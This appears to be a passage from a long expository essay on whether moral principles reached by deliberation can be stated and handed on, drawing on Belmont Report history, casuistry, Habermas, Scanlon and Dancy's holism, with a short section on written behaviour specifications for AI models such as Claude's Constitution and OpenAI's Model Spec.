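# Whether ethical principles can be stated and transferred apart from the deliberation that produced them

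## What the question asks

A moral principle is a general statement of what makes acts right or wrong, or of what counts for or against them. An example is "Do not reveal what you are told in confidence." People often reach principles by deliberation, exchanging and weighing reasons to decide what to do or accept, and then pass them on to others who took no part in it. Philosophers disagree about how much can be passed on this way. Moral generalists give principles a fundamental role in morality or moral judgement. Moral particularists deny this, and some think that a person of good judgement could do without principles altogether. The question now also matters in practice to companies that build AI systems, because they write down how they want those systems to behave and train them accordingly.

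Suppose the nurses at a clinic have no rule about secrets. A patient tells a nurse about an old conviction, the nurse mentions it to the patient's brother, and the patient stops coming. The nurses argue about the case. One compares it with a diagnosis that a colleague let slip at dinner, another with the case of a patient who threatened his neighbour. After many such arguments they agree on a sentence, "keep what you are told in confidence", and print it in a handbook. A year later, a new nurse who heard none of the arguments has only that sentence to guide her.

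### Origin, statement and use

Three questions about this story are easy to confuse. Did the principle originate in the nurses' deliberation? Does the sentence fully state what they came to accept? Can the new nurse, who took no part, apply the principle correctly?

The principle in the story plainly came from deliberation. People draw two opposite conclusions from that, and neither inference is sound. Some infer that the sentence means only what the arguments made it mean, so an outsider receives the words without their meaning. Others infer that, because the arguments ended in a sentence everybody accepted, the sentence must contain everything they accepted.

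The nurses may all have assumed that a nurse going off shift tells the next one what a patient said about his drinking. Nobody doubted it, so nobody wrote it down, and their seven-word rule, read literally, forbids it. In that case the rule omits something the nurses understood. But they might instead have noticed the gap and printed a full page on shift handovers, court orders and threats to third parties, and that page might leave out nothing that matters. Both wordings would have come from the nurses' deliberation, but only the full page would be adequate.

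People can differ in how well they apply the same text. Of two newcomers given the full page, one might fail to see that a remark made in a lowered voice in the car park was a confidence, while the other, who grew up among people who kept secrets, hardly needs more than the seven words. In *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, the philosopher Pekka Väyrynen borrows an example from the legal theorist H. L. A. Hart to show that applying any principle takes judgement. The rule "No vehicles in the park" is short and clear, but a park keeper who knows it by heart still has to decide whether a statue of a Jeep, put up as a war memorial, counts as a "vehicle".

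Whether a principle came from deliberation does not settle whether it can be stated and passed on without that deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) recounts Kant's view that people must be able to know the ultimate principle of morality a priori, that is, without relying on experience. Such a principle needs no meeting to produce it, but one can still ask whether anybody has worded it properly and whether a beginner can use it. People can also use the result of an argument they took no part in. Chemists may dispute an atomic weight for years, and a student can then use the figure without having heard any of the dispute. A moral principle may require more of the person who receives it. The student puts the number into an equation as it stands, whereas a new nurse told to keep patients' confidences has to recognise a confidence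 when she hears one.

### What counts as a principle

In *Reasons and Moral Principles*, Väyrynen sets out several conditions that a general remark about conduct must meet to be a principle in the sense that generalists and particularists dispute. It must support claims about cases that have not happened. "We have regretted it whenever we repeated a confidence" fails this condition because it only sums up the past and implies nothing about the next confidence. A principle must also be universal, in that it makes no essential reference to particular persons, times or places. If it was wrong for one nurse to talk and not for another, their cases must differ in some way that can be described without naming either nurse. A universal principle can still be very narrow. A rule about what patients disclose under anaesthetic is as universal as a rule about all patients, but less general.

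A principle must also be substantive. If "murder" just means "wrongful killing", then "murder is wrong" is true but trivial, and particularists can accept it. The principle in the nurses' handbook could become trivial in the same way if the nurses responded to every awkward case by saying that the patient had not really spoken "in confidence". The phrase would slowly come to mean "in such a way that repeating it would be wrong", and the principle would have no counterexamples because it would no longer be informative.

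Particularists can accept a handbook of ethical rules if its entries are rules of thumb that summarize how past cases turned out. They think people can consult these rules as one input among others, but they deny that the rules have any deeper authority.

A principle can serve as a standard, which explains why acts are right or wrong, or as a guide, which people use when deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success is but doesn't help someone choose shares, while "have a diversified portfolio" is much better advice. Utilitarians usually treat the principle of utility (roughly, that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness) only as a standard and use ordinary maxims for daily decisions. Kant seems to have wanted his categorical imperative to be both. By Väyrynen's test, a guide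 is valuable if conscientious people act well more reliably with it than without it, even if it doesn't explain why acts are right or wrong.

For the nurses, the standard might be that betraying trust wrongs the person who gave it, while the best guide might be a cruder rule, such as "say nothing about patients outside the ward". The handbook could then include an excellent guide without stating the standard, and the newcomers would behave well without knowing why. It is less clear how they would fare in a case the guide's writers had not foreseen.

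Principles also differ in strength. Under an overall principle, repeating a confidence is wrong whatever else is true of the act. Under a contributory principle, the fact that the patient spoke in confidence counts against repeating what he said, but something else, such as his neighbour's life, may count for more. (Many philosophers call the overall kind "absolute" and the contributory kind "pro tanto".) The difference matters when a profession has more than one principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains that if all acts of one type are wrong and all acts of another type are right, a single act of both types refutes one of the two principles. Nurses who hold "never repeat a confidence" and "always warn a person in danger" as overall principles must therefore give one up when the patient threatens his neighbour. They can keep both as contributory principles,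 but then a new nurse can't learn from the handbook which one prevails and has to weigh them herself.

### The forms of particularism and generalism

Particularism is a family of views that reject different things. The longer entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes five forms and pairs each with its denial, which is a form of generalism.

| Form of particularism | What the particularist holds | What the generalist holds |
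|---|---|---|
| Principle eliminativism | There are no moral principles. | There are some moral principles. |
| Principle scepticism | We lack sufficient reason to believe that there are any. | We have sufficient reason to believe that there are some. |
| Principled particularism | A principle explains each moral truth, but no finite set of principles explains them all. | Some finite set of principles explains all the moral truths. |
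| Anti-transcendental particularism | Moral thought and judgement do not depend on a suitable supply of principles. | Moral thought and judgement do depend on such a supply. |
| Principle abstinence | We should not let principles guide us. | It can be right to let principles guide us. |

One person can mix these. A particularist might be an eliminativist about exceptionless standards, say, and have no quarrel with guides.

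The forms also apply to different parts of the nurses' story. If eliminativism is true, there was never a principle for the nurses to state, although their sentence may be a handy summary. On principled particularism, which the philosopher Richard Holton has defended, every entry in the handbook may be correct, but no edition will ever be the last. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, has favoured the anti-transcendental form. It is weaker than eliminativism because it accepts that morality may happen to fall into patterns worth calling principles, and denies only that anything depends on whether it does. Väyrynen observes that some particularists have moved towards this form during the debate. On this view the handbook may be perfectly sound, but the new nurse's ability to judge does not depend on it.

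Principle abstinence is the view that a nurse might do better not to consult the principle about confidences, even if it is true and complete. The shorter Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes principles as at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need and that may lead her into error if she leans on them. A generalist who refutes eliminativism has not yet answered this worry, since the existence of a true principle about confidences does not show that these nurses found it or that a novice gains by consulting it.

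As Väyrynen points out, generalists and particularists can agree that some people follow principles and others judge without them. They disagree about whether people in either group can reliably judge correctly, so counting how many nurses recite rules to themselves would not settle the dispute.

### A short history

Aristotle warned against seeking more exactness in ethics than the subject allows. He held that ethical generalizations are true only for the most part, and that judging particular cases depends on something like perception. Later particularists have drawn on these ideas, though scholars still dispute whether Aristotle was a particularist.

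W. D. Ross gave the modern debate much of its vocabulary. In 1930 he proposed a list of prima facie duties, such as gratitude. Each always counts in favour of an act, but a weightier duty may override it. He did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what one ought to do overall, so he was a generalist about contributory principles and close to a particularist about overall ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains that his label caused confusion because "prima facie" suggests a duty that only appears to exist, such as a duty not to lie that disappears once one notices that everybody is playing a bluffing game. Ross meant a real duty that others can outweigh, and he later apologised for the term.

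In the 1960s, R. M. Hare built his moral theory on universalizability, the requirement that whoever judges one act wrong must judge the same of any act like it in the relevant respects. He argued from this to a form of utilitarianism. John McDowell took the opposite direction in 1979, describing the virtuous person as someone who knows what to do by seeing situations in a distinctive way, without applying universal principles. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), Dancy presented his conclusions as the mirror image of Hare's. He read Hare, contestably, as assuming that a reason in one case is a reason of the same kind in every case. Against this he set holism about reasons, on which the same fact can favour an act in one situation and count for nothing, or even count against it, in a different one. He thereby went further than Ross, also casting doubt on contributory principles, which say that a given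 feature always counts for or against an act.

### Why supervenience does not supply principles

A quick argument seems to give generalists the principles they want. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that the moral supervenes on the non-moral, which means that two acts cannot differ morally unless they, or the worlds around them, also differ in some other way. If one nurse did wrong in repeating a secret and another did not, something else must differ between the cases. Perhaps one patient had agreed to it. If we describe a right act and the whole world in which it occurred, down to the last detail, supervenience entails that any act matching the description must be right too. That is a universal and necessary truth about rightness, and it looks much like a principle.

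Both sides decline to count a full description of a judged case as a principle. Most of the description is irrelevant, like the fact, in Väyrynen's example, that the act took place east of Hollywood. Irrelevant detail can ruin an explanation, and the full description may be too complex for a human being to think. It would also be useless to the new nurse, who could apply it only if the situation somebody had already judged recurred exactly.

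Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith tried to close the gap with a further premise about how people learn moral words. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, their argument starts from complete natural descriptions N1, N2, N3 …, one for each way in which an act can be right. Let N stand for "N1 or N2 or N3 …" and M for rightness. Supervenience then yields the conditional (x)(Nx → Mx): whatever is N is right. So far N is only a long list, but people use the word "right" competently of acts they have never met before, and finite creatures cannot have learned to do so by meeting every item on the list. So the items must have something in common that learners can recognize, and a conditional containing that common element is a true overall principle.

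Dancy replied that learners could rely on a prototype. People class penguins as birds, although penguins cannot fly, because they share enough of the typical features of birds, and no single feature has to be common to the whole class. "Right" might work in the same way. If so, competence with the word does not prove that right acts share a common element, though Dancy's reply does not show that they lack one. Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are correct, they have shown only that competent speakers follow a pattern, perhaps without being aware of it, and not that those speakers can put it into words. A nurse could follow the pattern every time someone confided in her and still be unable to state it in a handbook.

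### Written principles for AI systems

AI systems are now among the newcomers who receive written principles. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it produce text of its own, including answers to questions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which developers use to change how a model behaves. A constitution or model spec is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude to read, with contributions from several Claude models, and the document has a central role in training them. OpenAI writes its Model Spec mainly for people, so that staff, users and policymakers can debate the behaviour it describes, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Neither company presents its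 document as a record of what its models actually do. OpenAI says a model's behaviour can differ from the spec partly because a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations. In October 2026 the company reorganised the Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to the need for good judgement where instructions give no guidance. OpenAI added that current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

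The new version contains confidentiality cases, two of which appear in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French news report. In one, a user who has told OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT about her pregnancy asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The message should mention dietary restrictions but not the pregnancy. In the other, a user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking, and the invitation for his birthday should propose ramen and mini-golf without mentioning his sobriety. In the restaurant case, OpenAI wants the model to act on the secret without passing it on. The seven words in the nurses' handbook do not settle whether that counts as keeping a confidence, and a strict reader might object that colleagues can guess a good deal from a sudden change of diet. OpenAI's example treats the message as acceptable despite this objection, but someone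 who had only the handbook's sentence would have to decide alone.

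## How deliberation produces a principle

Between 1974 and 1978, the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research did much what the nurses in the invented clinic did, and several of the people involved have described the process. The US Congress created the Commission after a series of scandals, the best known of which was at Tuskegee, Alabama. Bioethics Today's *In Memoriam*, a tribute to the Commission's staff philosopher, Tom Beauchamp, recounts that the government sponsored studies there of untreated syphilis in hundreds of African American men. Congress told the Commission to make recommendations on particular kinds of research and to identify the basic ethical principles that underlie research on human beings.

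The recommendations took up most of the members' time. Albert Jonsen, a commissioner who taught medical ethics and was then a Catholic priest, recalled in an interview for HHS, the US health department, that the members had no time to wonder what they were supposed to do because the law allowed only about 90 days for a report on research with human fetuses. They also studied psychosurgery and research on children, prisoners and people in institutions for the mentally infirm. About halfway through, they spent four days at Belmont House in Maryland discussing principles, and for the next two years they revised drafts of a short statement. Beauchamp, who wrote most of it, guessed in his own HHS interview that the Commission's recorded discussions of the text would fill fewer than 100 pages of transcript.

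The result was the Belmont Report, which contains three principles. Respect for persons requires researchers to obtain informed consent, beneficence requires them to weigh a study's risks against its benefits, and justice requires them to select subjects fairly. Jonsen told HHS that the members confined justice to the selection of subjects because that was where they had seen abuse, with researchers drawing on captive populations, minorities and the sick poor. The report does not directly address whether a poor country that supplies the subjects should also get the drug.

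### Agreement on cases and disagreement on reasons

The Commission had five scientists and six lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists, and one commentator predicted that it would settle matters of eternal principle by six votes to five. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on its staff, reported in *Equity and Principles* (1982) that the members never split between scientists and non-scientists. They came close to agreement even on detailed recommendations, so long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. They diverged when each of them asked which principles justified the result, with the Catholics appealing to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones.

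Toulmin concluded from this that citing a principle could not make the members' shared judgements more certain, because they were already surer of those judgements, for example about consent in research on five-year-olds, than of any principle that supposedly supported them. He thought that citing a principle instead connected a shared judgement with each member's other beliefs. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), he and Jonsen later built a general theory of moral reasoning on the experience.

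The theory implies that the judgements came before the principles. According to Reichlin (2026), Jonsen read the Belmont Report as an attempt to distil general ideas from conclusions the Commission had already reached on concrete questions. The National Academies' *Public Moral Discourse* instead describes the principles as the basis for the recommendations. The dates don't settle the order, because although the Belmont Report was the last to appear, the retreat took place halfway through, so the members worked on cases and principles side by side for two years. Beauchamp told HHS that he kept checking his draft against the other reports to make sure it did not contradict the Commission's actual reasoning. This supports Jonsen's account of the drafting, but the members may have been relying on the same principles all along without having written them down.

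The report on children is the hardest test of Toulmin's claim. Beauchamp (2006), in *Children and Clinical Research*, described about a year in which discussion repeatedly stalled over how much risk researchers may impose on children whom a study will not benefit. Some members feared that a strict limit would halt paediatric research and harm children who fell ill later. Others argued that exposing children to significant risk would use them for science without their consent. Most members were in between. The majority eventually accepted risks slightly above minimal, provided that the procedures resembled ones the children already knew and that the study was likely to yield important knowledge about their disorder.

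Two of the eleven filed dissents. Robert Cooke, a medical administrator from Wisconsin, objected that the Commission could justify its recommendation only by the principle of utility. Robert Turtle, a lawyer, also called the reasoning strictly utilitarian and complained that it made sick children doubly disadvantaged, by their illness and by the added risk. Both men rejected the majority's verdict because of the principle they saw behind it, which would be hard to understand if principles only linked an agreed verdict to private creeds.

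Toulmin told HHS in 2004 that perhaps two of the eleven members would disagree at the end of each topic, but that the members still agreed far more about which research was acceptable than about how to justify their view. The children's report is compatible with that observation, but it counts against his further inference that principles do not support judgements about cases, because a principle gave Cooke and Turtle a reason to vote no.

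Some of the dispute also comes from the word "principle". Toulmin's examples are whole outlooks, such as Catholic, Jewish or humanist. The three Belmont principles are much more modest, and the members did agree on them. In *The Birth of the Belmont Report*, Jonsen recalled that the scholars whose work informed the Commission had all repudiated a utilitarian approach. He also recalled that the obligation to respect the autonomy of anyone invited into research stood out from everything the members read. He said the commissioners believed as principlists, who reason from a few general principles, but worked as casuists, who reason from case to case. So they seem to have agreed that an experiment was wrong because nobody had asked the subjects, but disagreed about why asking matters. The National Academies classify this as overlapping consensus, in which people reach the same conclusion from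 different religious and philosophical premises.

These recollections, some almost thirty years old, do not always match. Beauchamp remembered spending a day on the final line-by-line edit with Jonsen and Toulmin in a government meeting room, but Jonsen remembered sitting at the typewriter in his San Francisco home with a different group. In his interview, Toulmin confused the Tuskegee study with another scandal, saying that doctors had injected cancerous substances. Toulmin's 1982 lecture and the written dissents therefore deserve more weight than the interviews.

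### How a casuist gets from a case to a maxim

Casuistry is the method of settling doubtful cases by comparing them with settled ones. Arras illustrates it in *Principles and Particularity* with research on people who cannot consent. The casuist begins with a paradigm case, one about which nobody has serious doubts, such as the Nazi doctors' experiments with lethal cold on prisoners. The casuist then draws a maxim from that case, a short rule that expresses what was wrong, such as "research requires the free and informed consent of its subjects".

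The casuist then turns to a doubtful case. The medical director of a reputable nursing home wants to find out why elderly patients with Alzheimer's disease refuse to eat, but the patients cannot give informed consent. The casuist draws the analogy by asking who the subjects are, what the researchers will do to them, where and when. The subjects are patients rather than an enslaved population, and the researchers will film their meals, not freeze them. The study will take place in a regulated home with a review board. It will begin only after the patients have lost the capacity to decide, their families have consented and an ethics committee has agreed to monitor it.

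The casuist then puts the cases in order. Research on children, for instance, lies between the death camp and the nursing home, and working through it shows which differences matter and how much. If the nursing-home study is far enough from the paradigm, it may go ahead without the patients' consent. Anyone stating the maxim would now have to add that research does not require the subjects' consent when they are incapable of giving it, the procedure is harmless, their families agree, and an independent committee supervises. Several maxims may bear on one case, and Jonsen describes the casuist's work as deciding which of them should rule it and to what extent.

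Beauchamp thinks that principles have been present in this procedure from the start. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, he argues that no number of facts can establish what anyone ought to do without a value premise. If one person will die without another's bone marrow, it follows that someone ought to donate only if we add a premise such as that everyone ought to help others survive by donating marrow. He makes the same point about analogies. A casuist who compares the nursing home with the death camp on consent, harm and supervision, and ignores the weather and the colour of the walls, needs a norm of relevance, which is not among the facts of any case. Jonsen uses maxims to decide between cases, but Beauchamp replies that these maxims are themselves principles.

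He adds the historical objection that casuistry declined after 1650 because people saw that skilled practitioners could justify opposite conclusions, each with a respectable chain of analogies. A badly chosen comparison at the beginning can distort every later case, and the method has no clear way to detect the error. Jonsen warned of a related danger in his talk on the Belmont Report, saying that unscrupulous people are eager to find exceptions that benefit themselves.

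Beauchamp is right that nobody can compare cases without some sense of what matters in them, but that sense need not be a principle the casuist could already write down. When the nurses compared the remark to the patient's brother with the diagnosis that slipped out at dinner, they saw the likeness before any of them had put it into words. Arras takes a middle position that fits their story. He accepts that principles begin as summaries of what people have decided about cases, but denies that they remain mere summaries. A rule of confidentiality expresses a value judgement, so it can give someone facing a new case a reason to keep quiet unless there is a good reason to speak.

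### Judgements and principles that correct each other

The political philosopher John Rawls proposed a method called reflective equilibrium. People start with their considered judgements, the moral convictions they are most confident in and least suspect of bias, such as that slavery is wrong. They look for principles that would account for these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever they have less reason to keep, and they continue until all their principles and judgements fit together coherently.

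Deliberation can revise either a principle or a judgment about a case. The nurses might first propose "never repeat what a patient tells you" and then notice that the rule would forbid warning a neighbour whom a patient has threatened. They are surer that someone should warn the neighbour than that the rule should have no exceptions, so they change the rule. Later they may notice that they have always told husbands about their wives' test results. Here they may trust the rule more than their habit and conclude that the habit was a mistake. A casuist can easily describe the first change, but the second is harder to describe for anyone who thinks that principles only summarize verdicts, because a summary of the nurses' past verdicts would have included telling husbands.

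Beauchamp and James Childress came to defend this method in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which spread a version of the Belmont principles through medicine. Arras recalls that an early edition contained a much-cited chart in which theories justified principles, principles justified rules, and rules justified judgements, so justification seemed to run only from the general to the particular. But in their original book proposal, quoted in Bioethics Today's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Beauchamp and Childress had already promised to use cases to test whether the principles were adequate. In 1994 Arras wrote that reformed principlists and moderate casuists were no longer far apart, because both accepted that cases and general norms shape each other.

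Reflective equilibrium shows how a group can improve its principles, but coherence is only limited evidence that they are correct. A clinic whose staff share a prejudice could make its judgements and rules fully consistent and still keep the prejudice. Two clinics that started from different convictions might also reach different rules, each in equilibrium. Defenders of the method widen it to include background theories and arguments from outside the group, which reduces the risk of preserving a shared prejudice but does not remove it. People who receive the principle afterwards face a further difficulty, because the equilibrium holds between the principle and many judgements about cases, and a handbook usually prints only the principle.

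### Agreements that leave the theory out

Toulmin found it puzzling that the commissioners could agree without agreeing why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, and regards it as a normal and often desirable way for a divided society to make decisions. The parties accept an outcome, and usually a modest reason for it, but say nothing about the deeper theory that might justify the reason. For example, judges with opposed philosophies can agree that an employer may not dismiss a worker for refusing to commit a crime, and they need not first settle whether liberty or welfare justifies the rule.

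Sunstein sees several advantages in this silence. People who must decide many cases have neither the time nor the ability to work out a complete theory of morality or law. Those who lose a case don't also have to lose an argument about fundamentals, and a later generation can change its mind about the reasons without overturning every earlier decision. He also recognizes two weaknesses. An agreement may rest on a shared error that only a deeper theory would expose, and a series of sensible local decisions may be inconsistent with one another.

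People can also do the reverse, agreeing on an abstraction and disagreeing about what it requires. Constitutional guarantees of equality or free speech work this way, and Sunstein calls such agreements incompletely specified. The Commission produced both kinds of agreement. Its recommendations on children or prisoners are detailed but leave their ultimate justification open, while the Belmont Report lists three principles without ranking them. Toulmin thought the members had been too easily satisfied with the general formulations and had not examined enough how to balance them against one another.

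Beauchamp and Jonsen, who both helped write the Belmont Report, describe the balance among its principles somewhat differently. Beauchamp told HHS that he had drafted it so that no principle automatically defeats another, but that in practice respect for persons comes first, because a study without adequate consent cannot proceed. Jonsen has said that a careful reading shows consent to have clear primacy. On another occasion he said that nothing in the report suggests an order of priority, although anyone who knew the debates of the time would see that respect for persons came first. A review board that has only the report has to guess how its principles should be ranked, and many boards may not have had even the report. When Jonsen spoke to a group of board members in Portland in the 1990s, he found that a large number knew the federal regulations but had never heard of the Belmont Report.

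### Whether agreement can make a norm valid

So far, deliberation has been a way of finding or improving principles. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas goes further in his discourse ethics, arguing that a moral norm is valid because it can win the agreement of those it affects in a properly conducted argument. He states this in two principles, which he labels (D) and (U).

Under the discourse principle (D), a norm can claim validity only if everyone affected by it does or could approve of it as a participant in a practical discourse, meaning an argument about which norms to adopt. Participants test a norm using the principle of universalization (U). The norm is valid only if everyone affected can freely accept the consequences and side effects it would foreseeably have for each person's interests if it were generally followed, and can prefer them to those of the known alternatives. The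 patients, the brother and the threatened neighbour, as well as the nurses, would therefore have to be able to accept the rule about confidences, knowing how it would affect them.

Habermas argues for (U) from what people take for granted when they argue. Anyone who seriously tries to convince others presupposes that nobody with something relevant to say has been excluded, that all may speak and object on equal terms, that speakers mean what they say, and that only the better argument will persuade them. He holds that these presuppositions, together with an idea of what justifying a norm involves, lead to (U). Many critics think the derivation falls short. A person might follow every rule of fair argument and still maintain that a norm is right even though it serves some people's interests badly. Ruling out that view takes a further moral premise, because the rules govern only how the person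 may defend it.

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), also connects morality with agreement but does not require people to meet. On his account, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced general agreement. Applying this test involves comparing objections. Suppose a principle allowed nurses to tell relatives whatever they thought helpful. Patients could object that they would lose control over who knows their secrets and would stop confiding. Relatives could object to a principle forbidding this, because they would sometimes miss useful information. If the patients' objection is stronger, they can reasonably reject the permissive principle. These objections are generic, meaning that anyone in the position of a patient or a relative would have them, so one careful nurse could work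 through them alone.

Habermas asks for an actual exchange, in which people can correct what others imagine about them, rather than a conversation the nurse imagines at her desk. He thinks each person is the final judge of his or her own interests, so nobody else can simply assign interests to an absent party. But people also describe their needs in inherited terms, and may describe them badly, so each person's account has to be open to criticism by the others. A nurse who imagines both sides of the conversation can't reliably meet either requirement. She will tend to ascribe to the patient whatever she would want in the patient's place.

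The Commission's work with prisoners is an example. Jonsen told HHS that the members had expected coercion from above, but found a very different kind, in which prisoners used places in research to pass favours to friends and punish enemies. Eleven thoughtful people reasoning about the typical prisoner would probably not have listed that among the objections. Scanlon could accept all of this. He can say that the commissioners had to learn which objections there were by visiting prisons, and that the objections, once known, determined what was wrong. On his view, the wrongness of exploiting prisoners did not depend on the visits.

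Real discussions never fully satisfy Habermas's conditions. Some people dominate, others are afraid to speak, and young children or people with severe dementia cannot take part, so an advocate has to imagine what they would say. He therefore treats every actual consensus as fallible. In his later work he says that moral rightness consists in what participants would accept under ideal conditions, unlike truth about the physical world, which can differ from anything people would agree on. This protects him from the objection that a crooked vote could make cruelty right. It also brings him closer to Scanlon than his demand for real conversation suggests. Both must then explain what agreement adds, because if people would accept a norm for good reasons, those reasons seem able to make it valid on their own.

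### How a community might create a norm

In *Articulating the Moral Community* (2018), Henry Richardson gives actual social processes a more definite role. He argues that the moral community, by which he means all persons, has the authority to add new norms to morality. He starts from the idea that existing duties are often indeterminate. One person owes another something, but morality does not yet specify exactly what. They may work out the details together, and others in the same situation may adopt their solution. If the solution becomes widely established and the moral community accepts it on reflection, it becomes a moral norm that binds even people who had no part in devising it.

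Beauchamp's example of how to make principles more specific can also illustrate this idea. A physician who also does research has a duty to current patients and another to advance knowledge for future ones, and the two can conflict. One solution permits a physician to take on both roles for the same patient only after disclosing the double role and any conflict of interest. Beauchamp says that this adds new obligations to disclose. On Richardson's view, a physician who kept silent before the solution took hold might have wronged nobody, but one who keeps silent afterwards does wrong, even though physicians' general duties have not changed.

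A sceptic can describe the same change without any new moral norm. Drivers have always had a duty not to endanger others, and once a country has settled on the left-hand side of the road, that duty requires them to keep left. Similarly, patients who have come to expect disclosure may have a claim to it under the old duty not to deceive them. It is also hard to tell when humanity has ratified a norm. The moral community has no assembly, and a practice can spread because powerful people prefer it and the rest have stopped objecting. Richardson answers that the acceptance must be reflective and that new norms must fit within the duties people already have. These conditions rule out the worst cases, but they leave much room for dispute about whether a particular norm meets them.

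### Cause, evidence and ground

Deliberation can relate to a principle in three ways, each with different consequences for someone who receives only the text. It may merely have caused the principle, which would have been just as correct if one of the nurses had thought of it alone. The minutes of the meetings might then help a newcomer understand a difficult phrase, but the principle's validity doesn't depend on them.

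Deliberation may also be evidence that the principle is sound. When Catholics, Jews and humanists reach the same verdict from different premises, their agreement supports it, much as agreement among several witnesses would. The commissioners' agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they had read the same papers and talked to one another for years. The wording of a principle doesn't convey this kind of evidence. The reader would also want to know who took part, which objections they heard and how many participants remained unconvinced. Someone who reads the rule about slightly increased risks to children in federal regulations cannot tell that it came out of a year of deadlock, or that two members thought its justification inadequate.

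If deliberation is what makes a principle valid, the principle holds because the right people accepted it, or would accept it, in the right way. Such a principle can still be handed on, just as a citizen who has never sat in parliament can read and obey a statute that owes its validity to one. But the newcomer's position towards the text changes. On Habermas's account, she can ask whether people like her could have agreed to it, and if the rule affects people whose interests nobody considered, they have a claim to reopen the argument. On Richardson's account, an established norm binds her from the first day, and she can help to shape the next one. Both accounts require some place where the discussion continues. The Commission wanted a standing ethics board to serve this purpose for the Belmont Report by interpreting it as research changed, but according to Jonsen, the federal regulations'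 requirement for such a board was being ignored by 1998.

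## Whether a principle can be stated when reasons change with context

The Belmont Report does not rank its three principles, so review boards have to guess how to weigh them. In weighing them, the boards assume that consent, benefit and fairness always count for something. Jonathan Dancy thinks nobody is entitled to assume that a feature of an act always counts merely because it has counted before. If he is right, the nurses have a worse problem than a rule that omits shift handovers. The fact that a patient spoke in confidence might be a reason for silence in one case and no reason at all in the next, and a more detailed rule would not obviously help.

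### The argument from holism

Dancy's argument begins with reasons of every kind and ends with moral principles:

1. A reason for an act is a feature of the situation that favours the act. Other features can affect whether it does so, or how strongly, without favouring anything themselves.
2. Because of those other features, a reason can lose its force or change sides from one case to the next, as holism says.
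3. Moral reasons are like other reasons in this respect, and so are the features that make acts right or wrong.
4. A contributory principle implies that some feature counts in the same direction wherever it occurs.
5. So we should not expect to find true contributory principles, and overall principles, which would have to combine the contributions, are no better off.

Dancy found in Hare the view that a reason always counts the same way, which he calls atomism. Väyrynen (2006), in *Moral Generalism*, defines atomism and the opposing view, holism, more carefully. An atomist can admit that some reasons vary, provided they depend on deeper ones that don't. A holist can admit that cruelty counts against an act in every possible case, provided this is due to the nature of cruelty rather than the nature of reasons. Holists often begin with examples outside ethics, where variation seems harmless.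 In an example Väyrynen reports, an apple's looking red is a reason to believe it is red only if the light is normal, but the normal light is not itself a reason to believe anything in particular.

Several kinds of circumstance can affect a reason. Suppose the brother of the patient with the old conviction asks the nurse about it. Her reason for saying nothing is that the patient told her in confidence. An enabler is a circumstance that must be present for this reason to count, perhaps that the conviction is the patient's own affair. If he had been repeating a newspaper story about a stranger, his request to keep it between them might have given her no reason at all. A disabler is a circumstance that stops a reason from counting. If the patient rang yesterday to say that she may tell his brother, it is still true that he told her in confidence, but this no longer favours keeping it from the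 brother.

An intensifier makes the reason stronger, as when the brother is the one person the patient begged her not to tell. An attenuator makes it weaker, as when half the town remembers the trial. Neither is a separate reason, since the fact that people remember the trial is not itself a reason to tell the brother anything. Dancy also allows that reasons can reverse. A ward manager who steals drugs might confide in each new nurse so that she feels bound to say nothing, and the fact that he spoke in confidence would then be a reason to report him.

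Disabling a reason is different from outweighing it. When a patient threatens his neighbour, the nurse should warn the neighbour, but the confidence still counts for something, and she may owe the patient an explanation afterwards, whereas she owes him none after the telephone call. Some generalists say that all the holists' cases involve outweighing. They could say that the thieving manager's confidence still counts a little towards silence, but that the thefts count far more against it. Väyrynen thinks examples alone can't settle this, because the two sides describe the same example differently, and their agreement about what the nurse should do doesn't show which description is right.

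### Putting the conditions inside the reason

Brad Hooker, Joseph Raz and Roger Crisp resist holism by arguing that a reason, described in full, counts the same way everywhere. On this view, the nurse's reason not to tell the brother is the whole fact that the patient told her something private about himself, in confidence, and has not released her from that confidence. Once he rings to release her, that whole fact is no longer true, so nothing has stopped being a reason.

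Garrett Cullity rejects the view that reasons stay the same across contexts, but he presents the case for it in his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002). One argument is that a fact can be a reason only if it is enough, by itself, to ensure that there is a reason. A patient's confiding in a nurse is not enough to give the nurse a reason for secrecy, since the patient can release the nurse from the confidence. Raz adds that if a confidence counts in one case and not in another, some difference between the cases must explain why. He thinks that whatever bears on the evaluation of an act is part of the reasons for or against it, because a reason is simply what counts. Crisp explains such differences using terms for virtues and vices. Some lies are dishonest and others are not, and lying is ultimately wrong-making through its dishonesty, which always counts against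 an act.

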